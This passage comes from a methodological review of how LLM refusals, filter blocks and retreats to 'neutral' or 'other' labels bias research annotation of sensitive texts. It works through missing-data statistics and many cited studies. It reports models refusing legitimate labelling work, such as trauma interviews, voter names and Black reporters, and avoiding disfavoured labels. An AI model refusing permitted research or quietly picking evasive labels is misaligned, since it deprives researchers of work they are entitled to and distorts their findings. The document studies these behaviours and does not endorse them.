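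The main results changed much less than one might expect from this error rate. Zahraei and colleagues define a "safety tax" as the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the refusal rate on benign ones. After they relabelled the flagged replies as answers, the average safety tax across all 26 models fell from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points.

Their central claim, which they call the "alignment veto", is that safety training blocks answers the model has already worked out. For each refused question, they looked at the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers just as its reply began, and compared the implied answer with the survey average. On sensitive questions, these implied answers were slightly closer to the survey average than the answers models gave openly. The gap was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it grew to 0.030 when they excluded the doubtful refusals. They suggest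 that replies containing a real answer had diluted the effect.

Results for individual models were much less stable. The safety tax fell from 20.5 points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic model, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya Expanse 8B. A researcher choosing a model by its refusal rate could have rejected FANAR because of the judge's mistakes.

The reviewers looked only at replies that the judge had marked as refusals, so the number of refusals it missed is unknown. A human check should include both accepted and rejected responses. Tian sampled 100 responses that the strict parser rejected and 100 that it accepted although they contained more than a bare number, and also included all 26 on which the parsers disagreed. Tian was the only coder, which is a weakness. Tian recoded 68 responses a week later and gave all of them the same values, but this shows only that Tian was consistent.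 Another person might have read some of them differently.

These studies suggest that a parser can handle most responses, a strong judge model can sort the rest, and people can check a sample from each group. Error rates for survey answers and harmful requests may not carry over to text labels, so researchers need to measure them again in each project.

### Three ways to score a missing label

Once the failures have been identified, the researcher has to decide what they do to the score. The usual choices are to drop them, to count them as errors, or to fill them in with a default class such as "not offensive". Let *a* be the accuracy on texts with a returned label, *r* the share of texts with a returned label, and *d* the share of the missing texts for which the default class happens to be correct. The three rules then give

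$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{drop:}\quad & a\\
\text{count as errors:}\quad & a\,r\\
\text{default class:}\quad & a\,r + d\,(1-r)
\end{aligned}
$$

Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025), in *CRADLE BENCH*, published results under the first two rules. Their benchmark consists of 600 Reddit posts that mental-health professionals labelled for seven kinds of crisis, including rape, child abuse, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no label for 14 posts because Google's filter blocked them. Here *r* is 586/600, so an accuracy of 80% on the returned posts would become

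$$0.80 \times \frac{586}{600} = 0.781$$

or 78.1% on all 600. The table gives the real scores for the three commercial models. A post can have several labels, and an exact match requires all of them to be right. Micro recall is the share of all the true labels that the model found, while macro recall is the average of the recall in each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Model and rule | Posts scored | Exact match | Micro recall | Macro recall |
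|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocks dropped | 586 | 78.2% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocks counted as errors | 600 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 600 | 81.8% | 87.3% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 600 | 82.2% | 87.0% | 80.3% |

Byun and colleagues put the first row in their main results and the second in an appendix. In the main results, Gemini has the best recall of the 15 models, which they single out as its strength. When the 14 blocked posts are counted as errors, Gemini drops to third on micro recall and second on macro recall, so it no longer looks like the best model for finding people in crisis.

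When blocked posts count as errors, F1 falls by less than accuracy does, because a blocked post produces no label and so adds a missed case but no false alarm. The published scores imply that Gemini's precision was 0.79 under both scoring rules, and its micro F1 fell only from 0.835 to 0.822.

The blocked posts were also unrepresentative. They made up only 2.3% of the benchmark's posts but, judging by the recall for each category, had six of its 40 child-abuse labels (15%). Only one of the 14 was labelled "no crisis", so assigning that label to all of them would have given an exact match of 76.5%, hardly better than counting them as errors, and would have mislabelled 13 posts that described a crisis.

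Assigning failed outputs to a default class does less harm when failures are rare and have little to do with the topic. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate texts for offensiveness and politeness on five-point scales. Some prompts described the annotator's age, gender or race, while others gave irrelevant details, such as a house number, or no details. Their program could not read 22 outputs from GPT-4o and three from Claude, and they recorded these as "not offensive" or "not polite".

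They did this to keep results comparable across versions of the prompt. Each text went through several versions, and removing a text because one version had failed would have left the versions with uneven sets of labels. They also considered the failure rate too small to matter, which seems fair for 25 outputs among tens of thousands.

A default label can hide the cause of a failure, and none of the causes here is evidence that a text was inoffensive or impolite. GPT-4o responded in Polish 14 times because the text was in Polish, so a parser that recognized the Polish words could probably have recovered those labels. In the other eight cases, the text was very short or a question, and GPT-4o responded with a request for more input. Claude's three failures involved the names of famous actors, which triggered its copyright safeguards.

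The same default would be a poor choice for a hate-speech project in which a filter blocks the most hateful posts. Labeling those posts "not hateful" would be wrong for most of them and would lower the estimated prevalence of hate. A separate "missing" code avoids this and still lets the researcher apply any of the three rules later.

How to score failed outputs depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Dropping them measures how well the model labels the texts for which it returns a valid label, while counting them as errors measures how well the whole system works, including the filter. Someone planning to use the system needs the second measure. However, counting failures as errors can understate the model's performance if a dropped connection or a badly chosen token limit caused them, so researchers should fix those failures before scoring.

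A researcher can also test whether a conclusion holds under the most extreme assumptions about missing ratings. Tian filled every missing rating of the AI system with 1 and every missing rating of the human with 7, and then did the reverse. The human originally led by 1.81 points on creativity, and this lead stayed between 1.12 and 2.24 points under the two extremes. The AI system originally led by 0.68 points on productivity, but the extremes ranged from a lead of 1.49 points to a deficit of about 0.25. The treatment of missing ratings could therefore change who leads on productivity, but not on creativity.

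### Comparing models on the texts they all answered

If two models fail on different texts, dropping the failures means that each model is scored on a different set of texts. One remedy is to compare them only on the texts that both answered.

In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models that can read images to name the emotion that a picture would most strongly evoke in people. They used three picture libraries with existing human ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 pictures, including 58 of the 692 in the International Affective Picture System. GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all from that library. The newer GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash blocked none.

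In the main results for that library, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted F1 of 66.9 and Gemini 3 Flash has 68.5, a gap of 1.6 points. But the first score covers 634 pictures and the second covers all 692. On the 634 pictures that both models answered, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.8, so the gap was 4.9 points. That is 3.3 points above its score on the full set, which suggests that the blocked pictures were harder than the rest. The gap looked smaller in the main results partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash's score left those pictures out.

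Comparing the models on shared pictures is fairer to them, but it leaves out the pictures that the filter blocked. Nowicki and colleagues warn that the remaining pictures are probably less intense. The 4.9-point gap therefore applies to this milder set and may differ for the nudity or violence that some researchers want to study. Gemini 3 Flash also gets no credit for answering 58 pictures that the older model blocked.

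The set of items that every model answered shrinks as models are added, and one restrictive model can remove most of it. In Eisner's puzzle benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 14 of the 600 puzzles, so a comparison of all 25 models on puzzles they all answered could use at most 14. A researcher would do better to leave the restrictive model out of the shared comparison and report its failure rate separately.

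## How do missing labels distort research findings?

Researchers usually label texts to estimate something, such as how common abuse is on a platform or whether one group posts more of it than another. When some labels are missing, they often calculate the estimate from the remaining labels. This is safe if the unlabeled texts resemble the labeled ones in whatever the researcher is measuring, but there is little reason to expect that, because filters and refusals depend on a text's content.

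### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians sort missing data by what affects the chance that a value is missing. Let *Y* be a text's true label, let *X* be what the researcher already knows about every text, such as its language and date, and let *R* = 1 if a valid label comes back. The three standard categories, which *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) sets out in general form, look like this for text labels:

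- Missing completely at random: *P*(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = *P*(*R* = 1). A connection that drops for a minute loses whichever posts the program was sending at the time.
- Missing at random: *P*(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = *P*(*R* = 1 | *X*). A filter blocks more Spanish posts than English ones, but within each language it blocks abusive and harmless posts at the same rate.
- Missing not at random: the chance of a label depends on *Y* even after the researcher has allowed for *X*. Within each language, the filter blocks abusive posts more often than harmless ones.

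Labels that are missing completely at random only reduce the sample size. If the chance of a missing label depends on something the researcher has recorded, such as language, the gaps can bias an estimate, but the researcher can correct it. Suppose a collection is half English and half Spanish, and 5% of the English posts and 15% of the Spanish posts are abusive, so the true prevalence is 10%. A filter blocks 1% of the English posts and 40% of the Spanish posts, whether or not they are abusive. Prevalence among the labelled posts is then 8.8%, because too few of them are Spanish. Weighting the rate in each language by its share of the original collection brings the estimate back to 10%. This correction doesn't work if the filter blocks abusive posts more often than other posts in the same language, because the rate within each language is then already wrong.

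Some researchers put refusals in the first category. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for scoring models on tests, groups safety refusals with slow connections and exceeded rate limits. The assumption is reasonable for a slow connection, but it fits safeguards badly. In CRADLE Bench, for example, Google's filter blocked only 2.3% of the posts, but those posts carried 15% of the child-abuse labels.

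Researchers can't tell from the returned labels alone which kind of missing data they have. To distinguish labels that are missing at random from labels that are missing not at random, they need the true labels of some texts the model failed to label.

### How blocked posts change the measured prevalence

Let *p* be the true prevalence of a category. Let *r*₁ be the return rate for texts that belong to it (the share for which a valid label comes back) and *r*₀ the return rate for texts that don't. Out of *N* texts, *Npr*₁ positive ones and *N*(1 − *p*)*r*₀ negative ones come back. If every returned label is correct, the prevalence among them is

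$$\hat{p} = \frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}$$

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them abusive, and a filter blocks 20% of the abusive posts and 0.5% of the others.

| | Posts | Blocked | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Other | 9,000 | 45 | 8,955 |
| All | 10,000 | 245 | 9,755 |

The measured prevalence is 800 / 9,755, or 8.2%. The filter blocked only 2.45% of the posts, but this lowered the estimate by nearly a fifth. A reader who saw "2.45% of posts could not be labelled" in a methods section would probably not worry.

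Collecting more posts would not correct the estimate. With these 9,755 labels, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 7.7% to 8.7%, which excludes the true 10%. With a million posts, the interval would be much narrower but still centred on 8.2%.

Written in odds, the formula becomes simpler:

$$\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

The bias therefore depends on the ratio of the rates at which abusive and harmless posts receive labels. A filter that blocked half of the abusive posts and half of the harmless ones would leave the estimate at 10%. One that blocked harmless posts more often than abusive ones would raise it.

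The researcher in the example doesn't know *r*₁ or *r*₀, but can still work out how far wrong the estimate could be. If none of the 245 missing posts were abusive, the prevalence would be 800 / 10,000, or 8.0%. If all of them were, it would be 1,045 / 10,000, or 10.45%. These are worst-case bounds, and the distance between them, 2.45 percentage points, equals the share of posts lost. In general, if a share *A* of all texts came back with the positive label and a share *m* did not come back at all, then

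$$A \le p \le A + m$$

The bounds require no assumption about why labels are missing, although they assume that the returned labels are correct. However, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) points out that they can be wide when much of the data is missing.

The true 10% lies near the top of this range and the measured 8.2% near the bottom. Dropping the missing posts means assuming that they are abusive at the same rate as the labelled ones, which would make about 20 of the 245 abusive, when 200 actually are. For a rare category that triggers a safeguard, dropping the unlabelled posts will usually give an estimate near the lowest possible value.

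### A false difference between two groups

Suppose the researcher has another 10,000 posts from a second group. Again 1,000 are abusive, but the filter blocks only 5% of those, perhaps because this group's insults are milder or in a language the filter handles less well. It still blocks 0.5% of the other posts. The measured prevalence is 950 / 9,905, or 9.6%.

The second group now appears about 17% more abusive than the first, although the true rates are identical. A standard significance test would give a p-value of about 0.0006, so the researcher would have no statistical reason to doubt the difference. The worst-case bounds, however, run from 8.0% to 10.45% for the first group and from 9.5% to 10.45% for the second. Because these ranges overlap, the labels are compatible with no difference between the groups.

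Gaps of this size between groups are realistic. When Im and colleagues asked models to rewrite hateful posts, the refusal rate for posts about nationality was about twice the rate for posts about gender.

The odds formula applies to each group separately, so the odds ratio between two groups is still correct whenever *r*₁/*r*₀ is the same in both. Suppose the true prevalence of abuse is 10% in one group and 20% in the other, and the filter blocks 20% of abusive posts and 0.5% of the rest in both. The measured rates are 8.2% and 16.7%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, but the odds ratio is still 2.25. Logistic regression estimates odds ratios, so its coefficients can be right even when every prevalence estimate is wrong. The coefficients are biased when *r*₁/*r*₀ differs between the groups, as in the example with identical true rates, where the odds ratio should be 1 but is measured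 as 1.19.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured how the treatment of refusals affects a comparison between groups. Their study was an audit of bias in generated text rather than a labelling study. They asked three small open-weight models how they would feel about situations such as renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental illness. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none.

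Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring, which hides differences in how often a model refuses prompts about different groups. Including Llama's refusals didn't reveal the difference, because most of the scoring tools treated a polite refusal as unbiased. This made Llama appear less biased against North Koreans, the group it refused to answer about more often. Without refusals, one model judge found bias in answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as in answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03. For another judge, it fell from 4.96 to 3.78.

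In a second set of prompts, about what action to take, Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original search pattern missed 20 of the refusals about North Koreans because they contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the pattern recognised only the straight kind. Without a correction, the measured ratio would have been only 1.15.

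These prompts differ from ordinary research texts in more than one way, and in real collections groups also write about different things. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the description of a person. A model had to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant reported the colour of a second chip, and the model rated the report's reliability, with 0.5 meaning the report was worthless. In the most extreme of ten model configurations, the model declined to assess the reporter (and so used 0.5) in 46% of sessions when the prompt called the reporter Black and 9% when it called the reporter white.

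When the models did assess a reporter, they trusted the Black one slightly more. Averaging only those sessions would therefore suggest a small advantage for the group whose reports they ignored most. If the average trust in assessed reporters were 0.70 for both groups, an invented figure, then including the declined sessions would give

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Black reporter:}\quad & 0.54 \times 0.70 + 0.46 \times 0.50 = 0.61\\
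\text{white reporter:}\quad & 0.91 \times 0.70 + 0.09 \times 0.50 = 0.68
\end{aligned}
$$

A trust game is very different from labelling posts, but it shows that mentioning a group can by itself cause the gap in missing answers.

### Harmful videos on TikTok

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, studied how much harmful content TikTok shows people in France, Italy and Sweden. They set up accounts with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos by scrolling and searching for harm-related keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a sample of the videos as harmful or not, using 13 categories of harm. In the main version, it received eight still frames from each video, the caption and an audio transcript; in a second version, it received the whole video.

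Google's filter blocked about 1.1% of the inputs, 64 of 5,323 in the main version and 57 of about 5,300 in the other. The rate varied widely by category, from about 4.8% for videos that came up in searches for nudity to zero or nearly zero for dangerous challenges, gambling, and alcohol, tobacco and drugs. It was 2.6% for sexually suggestive content, 0.7% for graphic content and 0.5% for disordered eating.

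These category rates are based on very few blocked videos. Saffari and Pierri could assign a blocked video to a category only if it came from a keyword search, as 23 of the 64 did. The other 41 appeared while an account was scrolling. The published sample sizes imply that the 4.8% for nudity represents roughly 12 blocked videos, which would give it a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The category also comes from the search term, and one of the terms for nudity was "underwear", so 4.8% is not the block rate for videos that actually contain nudity, which may well be higher.

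The percentages don't apply to written posts because the inputs were images with some text. A filter that blocks nudity in an image might allow a written description of it.

In Saffari and Pierri's study, 96 of the 5,323 inputs (1.8%) had no usable label, either because they were blocked or because the program could not read the reply. Saffari and Pierri calculated the harm rate twice, first counting all 96 as harmless and then counting them all as harmful. The gap between the two rates equals the share of inputs without a usable label, so blocks on this scale can't change the overall harm rate much.

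| Country | Reported harm rate | Missing videos all harmless | Missing videos all harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 27.0% | 26.5% | 28.4% |
| Italy | 35.5% | 35.0% | 36.5% |
| Sweden | 28.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

Italy has the highest rate of harmful videos whatever the missing videos contained. Saffari and Pierri conclude that the ranking of all three countries holds, but the order of France and Sweden holds only if the missing videos were similar in both countries. If France's missing videos were all harmful and Sweden's all harmless, France's rate would be 28.4% and Sweden's 27.5%.

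The same small loss can greatly distort the estimate for a single category. In a subset of 3,417 videos, the main version labeled 45 (1.3%) as nudity. The filter blocked 1.2% of the inputs in that version, so if most of the blocked videos showed nudity, its true prevalence would be nearly double the measured rate. In this audit, a researcher could ignore the filter when measuring overall harm but not when measuring nudity.

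Wrong labels affected the overall rate more than missing ones did. In a sample of 290 videos that people had also labelled, Gemini missed 48 harmful videos and flagged 24 harmless ones. When Saffari and Pierri adjusted for such errors, the estimate for the 40-year-old French accounts rose by half, to about 49%. The small sample makes this adjustment uncertain, but the missing labels could shift the main rates by no more than three points.

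### Interviews with survivors of firearm violence

The losses in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* were about forty times as large. Its data were interviews, recorded between 2013 and 2015, with 21 Black men who had gone to a trauma centre near Washington, DC, with violent injuries. To protect the men, the researchers ran two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, on university servers, so no provider filter was involved. The models refused 44% of requests on average and ignored up to 65% of some men's accounts.

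The refusals were concentrated in particular kinds of speech. The models almost always refused passages containing a racial slur, even though the men were not using it as an insult. The researchers also name African American English, the dialect many of the men spoke, and passages about sex and race as triggers. The original project was partly about high-risk sexual behaviour among young men exposed to violence, so the models tended to skip the material the project was meant to collect.

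The evidence on dialect is weaker than the evidence on slurs. The researchers did not give the models the same passages in standard English, and the passages in dialect also contained violence and swearing. The breakdown of reasons is also rough because they sorted the refusals by keyword. Their list for gender includes "man" and "men", which a refusal could contain just because it mentioned the men in the interviews.

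The models' task was to find themes without a fixed list of categories. Human coders had settled on 11 themes, such as masculinity and feelings about retaliation, and the researchers calculated the share of these that the models also found. This share averaged 71% across 118 runs with different prompts and ways of dividing the interviews. Both this share and the relevance of the themes had almost no correlation with the share of requests refused (below 0.2 in either direction).

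This measure can understate the harm from refusals because a model gets credit for a theme if it finds it once anywhere in 21 long interviews. If a theme appears in five passages and the model refuses each independently with a probability of 44%, the chance of losing all five is 0.44⁵, or less than 2%. The model will therefore probably find a common theme even if it refuses many passages. It may miss a theme that only one man raised. It may also miss a theme that itself triggers refusals, because the refusals are then not independent.

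Counting themes would be much riskier than listing them. If the models found retaliation in 10% of all passages and refused another 44%, the true share could be from 10% to 54%. Any total would also underrepresent the men whose accounts the models mostly left out.

### An age gap that more than doubled

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) directly measured how missing labels change a finding. They asked three models to infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, a common step in research on representation and discrimination. The state's voter file records people's age, party and self-reported race, so the researchers could calculate each result with the true labels and again with a model's labels.

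Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable race label for only 49% of the voters. It refused for 21%, answered "Unknown" for 29%, and gave an unusable category for about 1%. The prompt offered "Unknown" as an option, so it is a residual label and not an invalid output, but the researcher still does not know those voters' race.

Haiku gave no usable label to 75% of Black voters, 68% of white voters, 29% of Asian voters and 18% of Hispanic voters. The sample was 25% Black, but Haiku classified only 9.7% of the voters it labelled as Black. The prevalence formula shows how much of this came from missing labels. The return rate was 0.25 for Black voters and, from the published figures, about 0.57 for everyone else:

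$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.25}{0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.57} = 0.13$$

Missing labels alone would thus have cut the share from 25% to about 13%, and wrong labels took it the rest of the way.

The effect on the age gap was more surprising. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels put the gap at 10.3 years. Pipal and colleagues split the error of 6.0 years into two parts. Let Δ be the true gap, Δ̂ the gap from Haiku's labels, and Δ*ₛ* the gap among the voters Haiku labelled, calculated with their true races. Then

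$$\hat{\Delta} - \Delta = \underbrace{(\hat{\Delta} - \Delta_S)}_{\text{wrong labels: } 1.6} + \underbrace{(\Delta_S - \Delta)}_{\text{missing labels: } 4.4}$$

Missing labels accounted for 4.4 years of the 6.0-year gap. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" were 55.0 years old on average, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, so the voters who remained were younger than Black voters overall. Distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, which would make older people's names harder to classify, but the study can't confirm this. Weighting the labelled voters by race would not correct the gap, because the chance of a missing label depends on age within each race.

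Pipal and colleagues also removed each type of missing answer separately, using voters' true races throughout. The table shows how this changed the size of two gaps between white and Black voters. The second gap is in the share registered as Democrats, which was 20.4% for white voters and 73.3% for Black voters.

| Voters removed | Age gap (truly 4.3 years) | Registration gap (truly 52.9 points) |
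|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusals | −1.3 years | +0.8 points |
| "Unknown" answers | +3.4 years | −3.5 points |
| All without a usable label | +4.4 years | −4.2 points |

The first row is the closest available measurement of how refusals alone affect a research finding. Refusals reduced the age gap by about 30%, to 3.0 years, because the Black voters Haiku refused to classify were younger than average. The registration gap changed by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The "Unknown" answers had a larger effect on the age gap, in the opposite direction, so counting both as one kind of missing label would have hidden the refusals' effect.

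The registration gap was far too small with Haiku's labels, at about 34 points, but mostly because of wrong labels rather than missing ones. The same missing labels can therefore badly distort one finding and barely affect another in the same dataset, depending on whether the people or texts lost are unusual in the outcome under study.

These errors did not show up in the accuracy figures. Haiku had the largest error in the age gap, yet it was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled in the four main racial groups, the highest figure for any tool in the comparison, because it had mostly skipped the difficult names. Gemini 2.5 Flash left about 10% of voters without a usable label, but this shifted the age gap by only about a quarter of a year. The open-weight Qwen 2.5 7B left about 5% without one, with almost no effect.

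The study covers one state, and its sample deliberately contains similar numbers of white, Black and Hispanic voters. It also involves classifying people by race from their names, a request that is itself sensitive. In a study of abusive posts, the sensitive part is usually the text rather than the request, so the size and direction of the bias could be different.

### Regression coefficients

No published study seems to have measured how refusals or blocked requests change a regression coefficient in a project that labels sensitive texts. To measure this, researchers would need to have people label the texts that the model did not, then run the same regression with and without those texts.

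There is evidence that wrong labels can reverse a result. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) compared ChatGPT's labels with those of human experts on interviews that included refugees. In one regression, the coefficient for whether a family's eldest child was a boy was negative and not significant with the human labels, but positive and significant with ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's errors were related to the families' characteristics. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models disagree often enough for the choice of model to affect such estimates. Missing labels can presumably also distort a regression if they are related to its variables. However, the 2023 study used a version of ChatGPT that is old by current standards, and it examined wrong labels rather than missing ones.

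The other evidence comes from simulations. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested methods that combine a small number of true values with a model's predictions for everything else. In one test, the true values were house prices, and expensive houses were two, five or ten times as likely as cheaper ones to have a recorded price. Every method gave biased coefficients, including ordinary regression on the recorded prices, and the size and pattern of the bias varied across coefficients. A filter that blocks the most abusive posts creates the same problem in reverse, because the highest values are the most likely to be missing. To correct for it, researchers need some information about the blocked texts.

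## Can safety training bias the labels that do come back?

Safety training may bias the labels that models return, although nobody has yet isolated the effect. A model can return a valid label for every text and still avoid the labels that its training discourages. Most schemes make this easy because they include a residual label, such as "neutral", "other" or "unclear". If a model labels a hostile post "neutral" to avoid judging it, the program will still record a success. Instructions to answer only with a label nearly eliminated refusals in some models, but they may add to the bias because a model that would have refused now has to choose a label.

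If 1,000 of 10,000 posts are abusive and a model labels 200 of those "other", the measured prevalence falls from 10% to 8%, much as if a filter had blocked them. But because no labels are missing, worst-case bounds would not reveal the error.

The same answer can be invalid under one codebook and a valid label under another. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether posts were for or against a politician or policy, and allowed only the answers FAVOR and AGAINST. Llama 3 8B often answered "neutral" anyway. The researchers could count those answers because the scheme had no neutral label, but with one, the answers would have looked like ordinary results.

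### Pro-Russian posts labelled as neutral

*A bias towards neutrality?* (Rogers and Zhang, 2025) tests whether safety training leads models to overuse a neutral label. The dataset contains more than 14,000 posts about the Russia-Ukraine war from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, written between February 2022 and July 2023. Rogers and Zhang asked GPT-3.5 to summarise the narratives in at most 20 words each and label their stance as pro-Russian, pro-Ukraine or neutral. The prompt listed slang used by each side, such as "UkNazi" for Ukrainian soldiers, and described neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame.

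Working with subject experts, the researchers then corrected the labels they thought were wrong, mostly from neutral to pro-Russian. This changed the main finding from a largely neutral discussion on Weibo, according to GPT-3.5's labels, to one in which most posts favoured Russia, according to the experts. Neutrality is also the Chinese government's official position on the war.

To see whether safety training might be responsible, Rogers and Zhang used four open-weight models whose refusals Leidinger and Rogers had measured in an earlier study. That study prompted the models with unfinished questions about more than 170 social groups, such as "Why are old women", that were likely to bring out stereotypes. Llama 2 refused most often. Mistral 7B also refused a majority of the prompts, Qwen 1.5 refused fewer than half, and Falcon 7B refused far fewer and often completed the stereotype.

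Rogers and Zhang gave these four models the same Weibo posts and the same prompt. All four labelled most of the posts neutral. Llama 2 used the neutral label most, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, the same order as for refusals. But the models differed much less in how often they chose neutral than in how often they refused.

### What the matching order can show

If safety training were the main cause of the neutral labels, Falcon should have used far fewer of them than Llama 2. Falcon used a similar number, which suggests that most of the neutral labels had a cause common to all the models, such as the prompt or the difficulty of the posts. Safety training might still explain the small differences between the models.

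The matching order is weak evidence even for that. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings will be identical 4.2% of the time. And if the match is not a coincidence, any other difference between the models that follows the same order could explain it.

A different prompt might also have produced a different order. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, asked three small open-weight models to label 280 tweets as for abortion, against it or neither, using four versions of the instructions. According to the dataset's own labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against. The table gives the share each model labelled as against.

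| Instructions | Mistral | Qwen | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 43.9% | 43.9% | 27.9% |
| Stress safety and avoiding harm | 37.1% | 46.1% | 25.0% |
| Describe the model as a text-classification function | 38.2% | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Let the model reason first | 53.9% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

All three models underestimated opposition to abortion with every prompt, but Mistral's estimate was lower than Qwen's with two prompts and higher with another. Rogers and Zhang used only one prompt to compare their models.

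The safety wording lowered Mistral's figure by 6.8 points, but the "function" wording, which did not mention safety, lowered it by 5.7 points. The 6.8-point drop is therefore not direct evidence that concern for safety makes a model more neutral.

Differences in ability could also explain part of the order. Dubreuil and colleagues found that Falcon 7B had a weighted F1 between 0.48 and 0.51 on English posts split evenly between for and against, where random guessing would score about 0.50. A model that guesses on Chinese posts may use "neutral" less often than a more capable one simply because it spreads its guesses over all three labels.

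Rogers and Zhang print the four models' labels for five posts that the experts considered pro-Russian. Falcon labelled two of them neutral and two others pro-Ukraine. Llama 2 labelled three neutral and had apparently misread one of those three. That post was about the capture of a Ukrainian who had insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother, but in Llama 2's summary Russian forces had captured the mother. Five posts are weak evidence about all 14,000, but in these examples Falcon's labels were less often neutral and still no closer to the experts' labels.

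The experts' labels are open to dispute. They corrected GPT-3.5's labels rather than labelling the posts independently. One post was about a man who left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee. The experts called it pro-Russian because such stories stigmatise refugees. But the story does not blame either side for the war, so a model following the prompt's definition had some reason to call it neutral.

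All of these models are also old. Newer ones may recognise implied stances better, and their safety training may differ.

### Bengali comments labelled "other"

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) reports heavy use of residual labels for more than 58,000 Bengali social media comments. ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude labelled the comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm, and people also labelled 500 of them. The table shows how many of the 500 received each label.

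| Label | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: other | 291 | 427 | 390 | 441 | 169 |
| Topic: technology | 20 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| Topic: sports | 12 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Sentiment: neutral | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Hateful | 46 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

ChatGPT labelled nine comments as hateful, so it found at most a fifth of the 46 that people had identified.

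Pramanik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the closed set of labels and the instructions. The guidelines for both people and models were to choose "other", "neutral" or "no" when in doubt, and the models' prompt included a further instruction to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. In discussing limitations, however, they suggest that safety training makes models avoid labelling comments as hateful or sarcastic.

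The topic labels give some reason to doubt that safety training was the main cause. ChatGPT used "sports" a quarter as often as people did and "technology" a tenth as often, so it underused these labels about as much as it underused "hateful". A model has no obvious safety reason to avoid "sports" or "technology".

The instructions can't be the whole explanation either, because any effect they have depends on the model. Claude had the same instructions but used "other" and "neutral" much less than people did, and it labelled 231 comments negative while people labelled 90.

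Checking whether several models agree would not reveal the problem. All four models labelled the same fifth of the collection, and they usually agreed that a comment was not sarcastic but never all agreed that one was. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several labellers, was about zero for sarcasm. These results support Rogers and Zhang's concern that researchers might take agreement between models as a reason to skip expert reading.

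### The model's own idea of toxicity

A model may also underuse a label because its definition of the label differs from the dataset's. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on several datasets of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar in meaning the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.62.

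Additional instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when they had just the name of the task. Because there were only two labels, this means the models kept their original answer in about two-thirds of these cases. For errors made with more than 90% stated confidence, the correction rate was 20.8%. Some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the datasets, in which case the model was right to keep its answer.

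Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from the wrong dataset. Narrow definitions, which counted only attacks on groups such as a race or religion, led the models to under-label by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones led them to over-label by 9 to 13 points. The models' stated confidence barely changed, so a researcher would not have noticed either error from it.

A shortage of "toxic" labels can therefore come from a mismatch in definitions, even if the model isn't biased against using the label. But the two explanations overlap, because safety training may be one way a model learns what counts as toxic. Casanova and colleagues could not separate the effects of deliberate safety constraints from those of limited ability, because all nine models had already been instruction-trained.

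### Reluctance or poor recognition?

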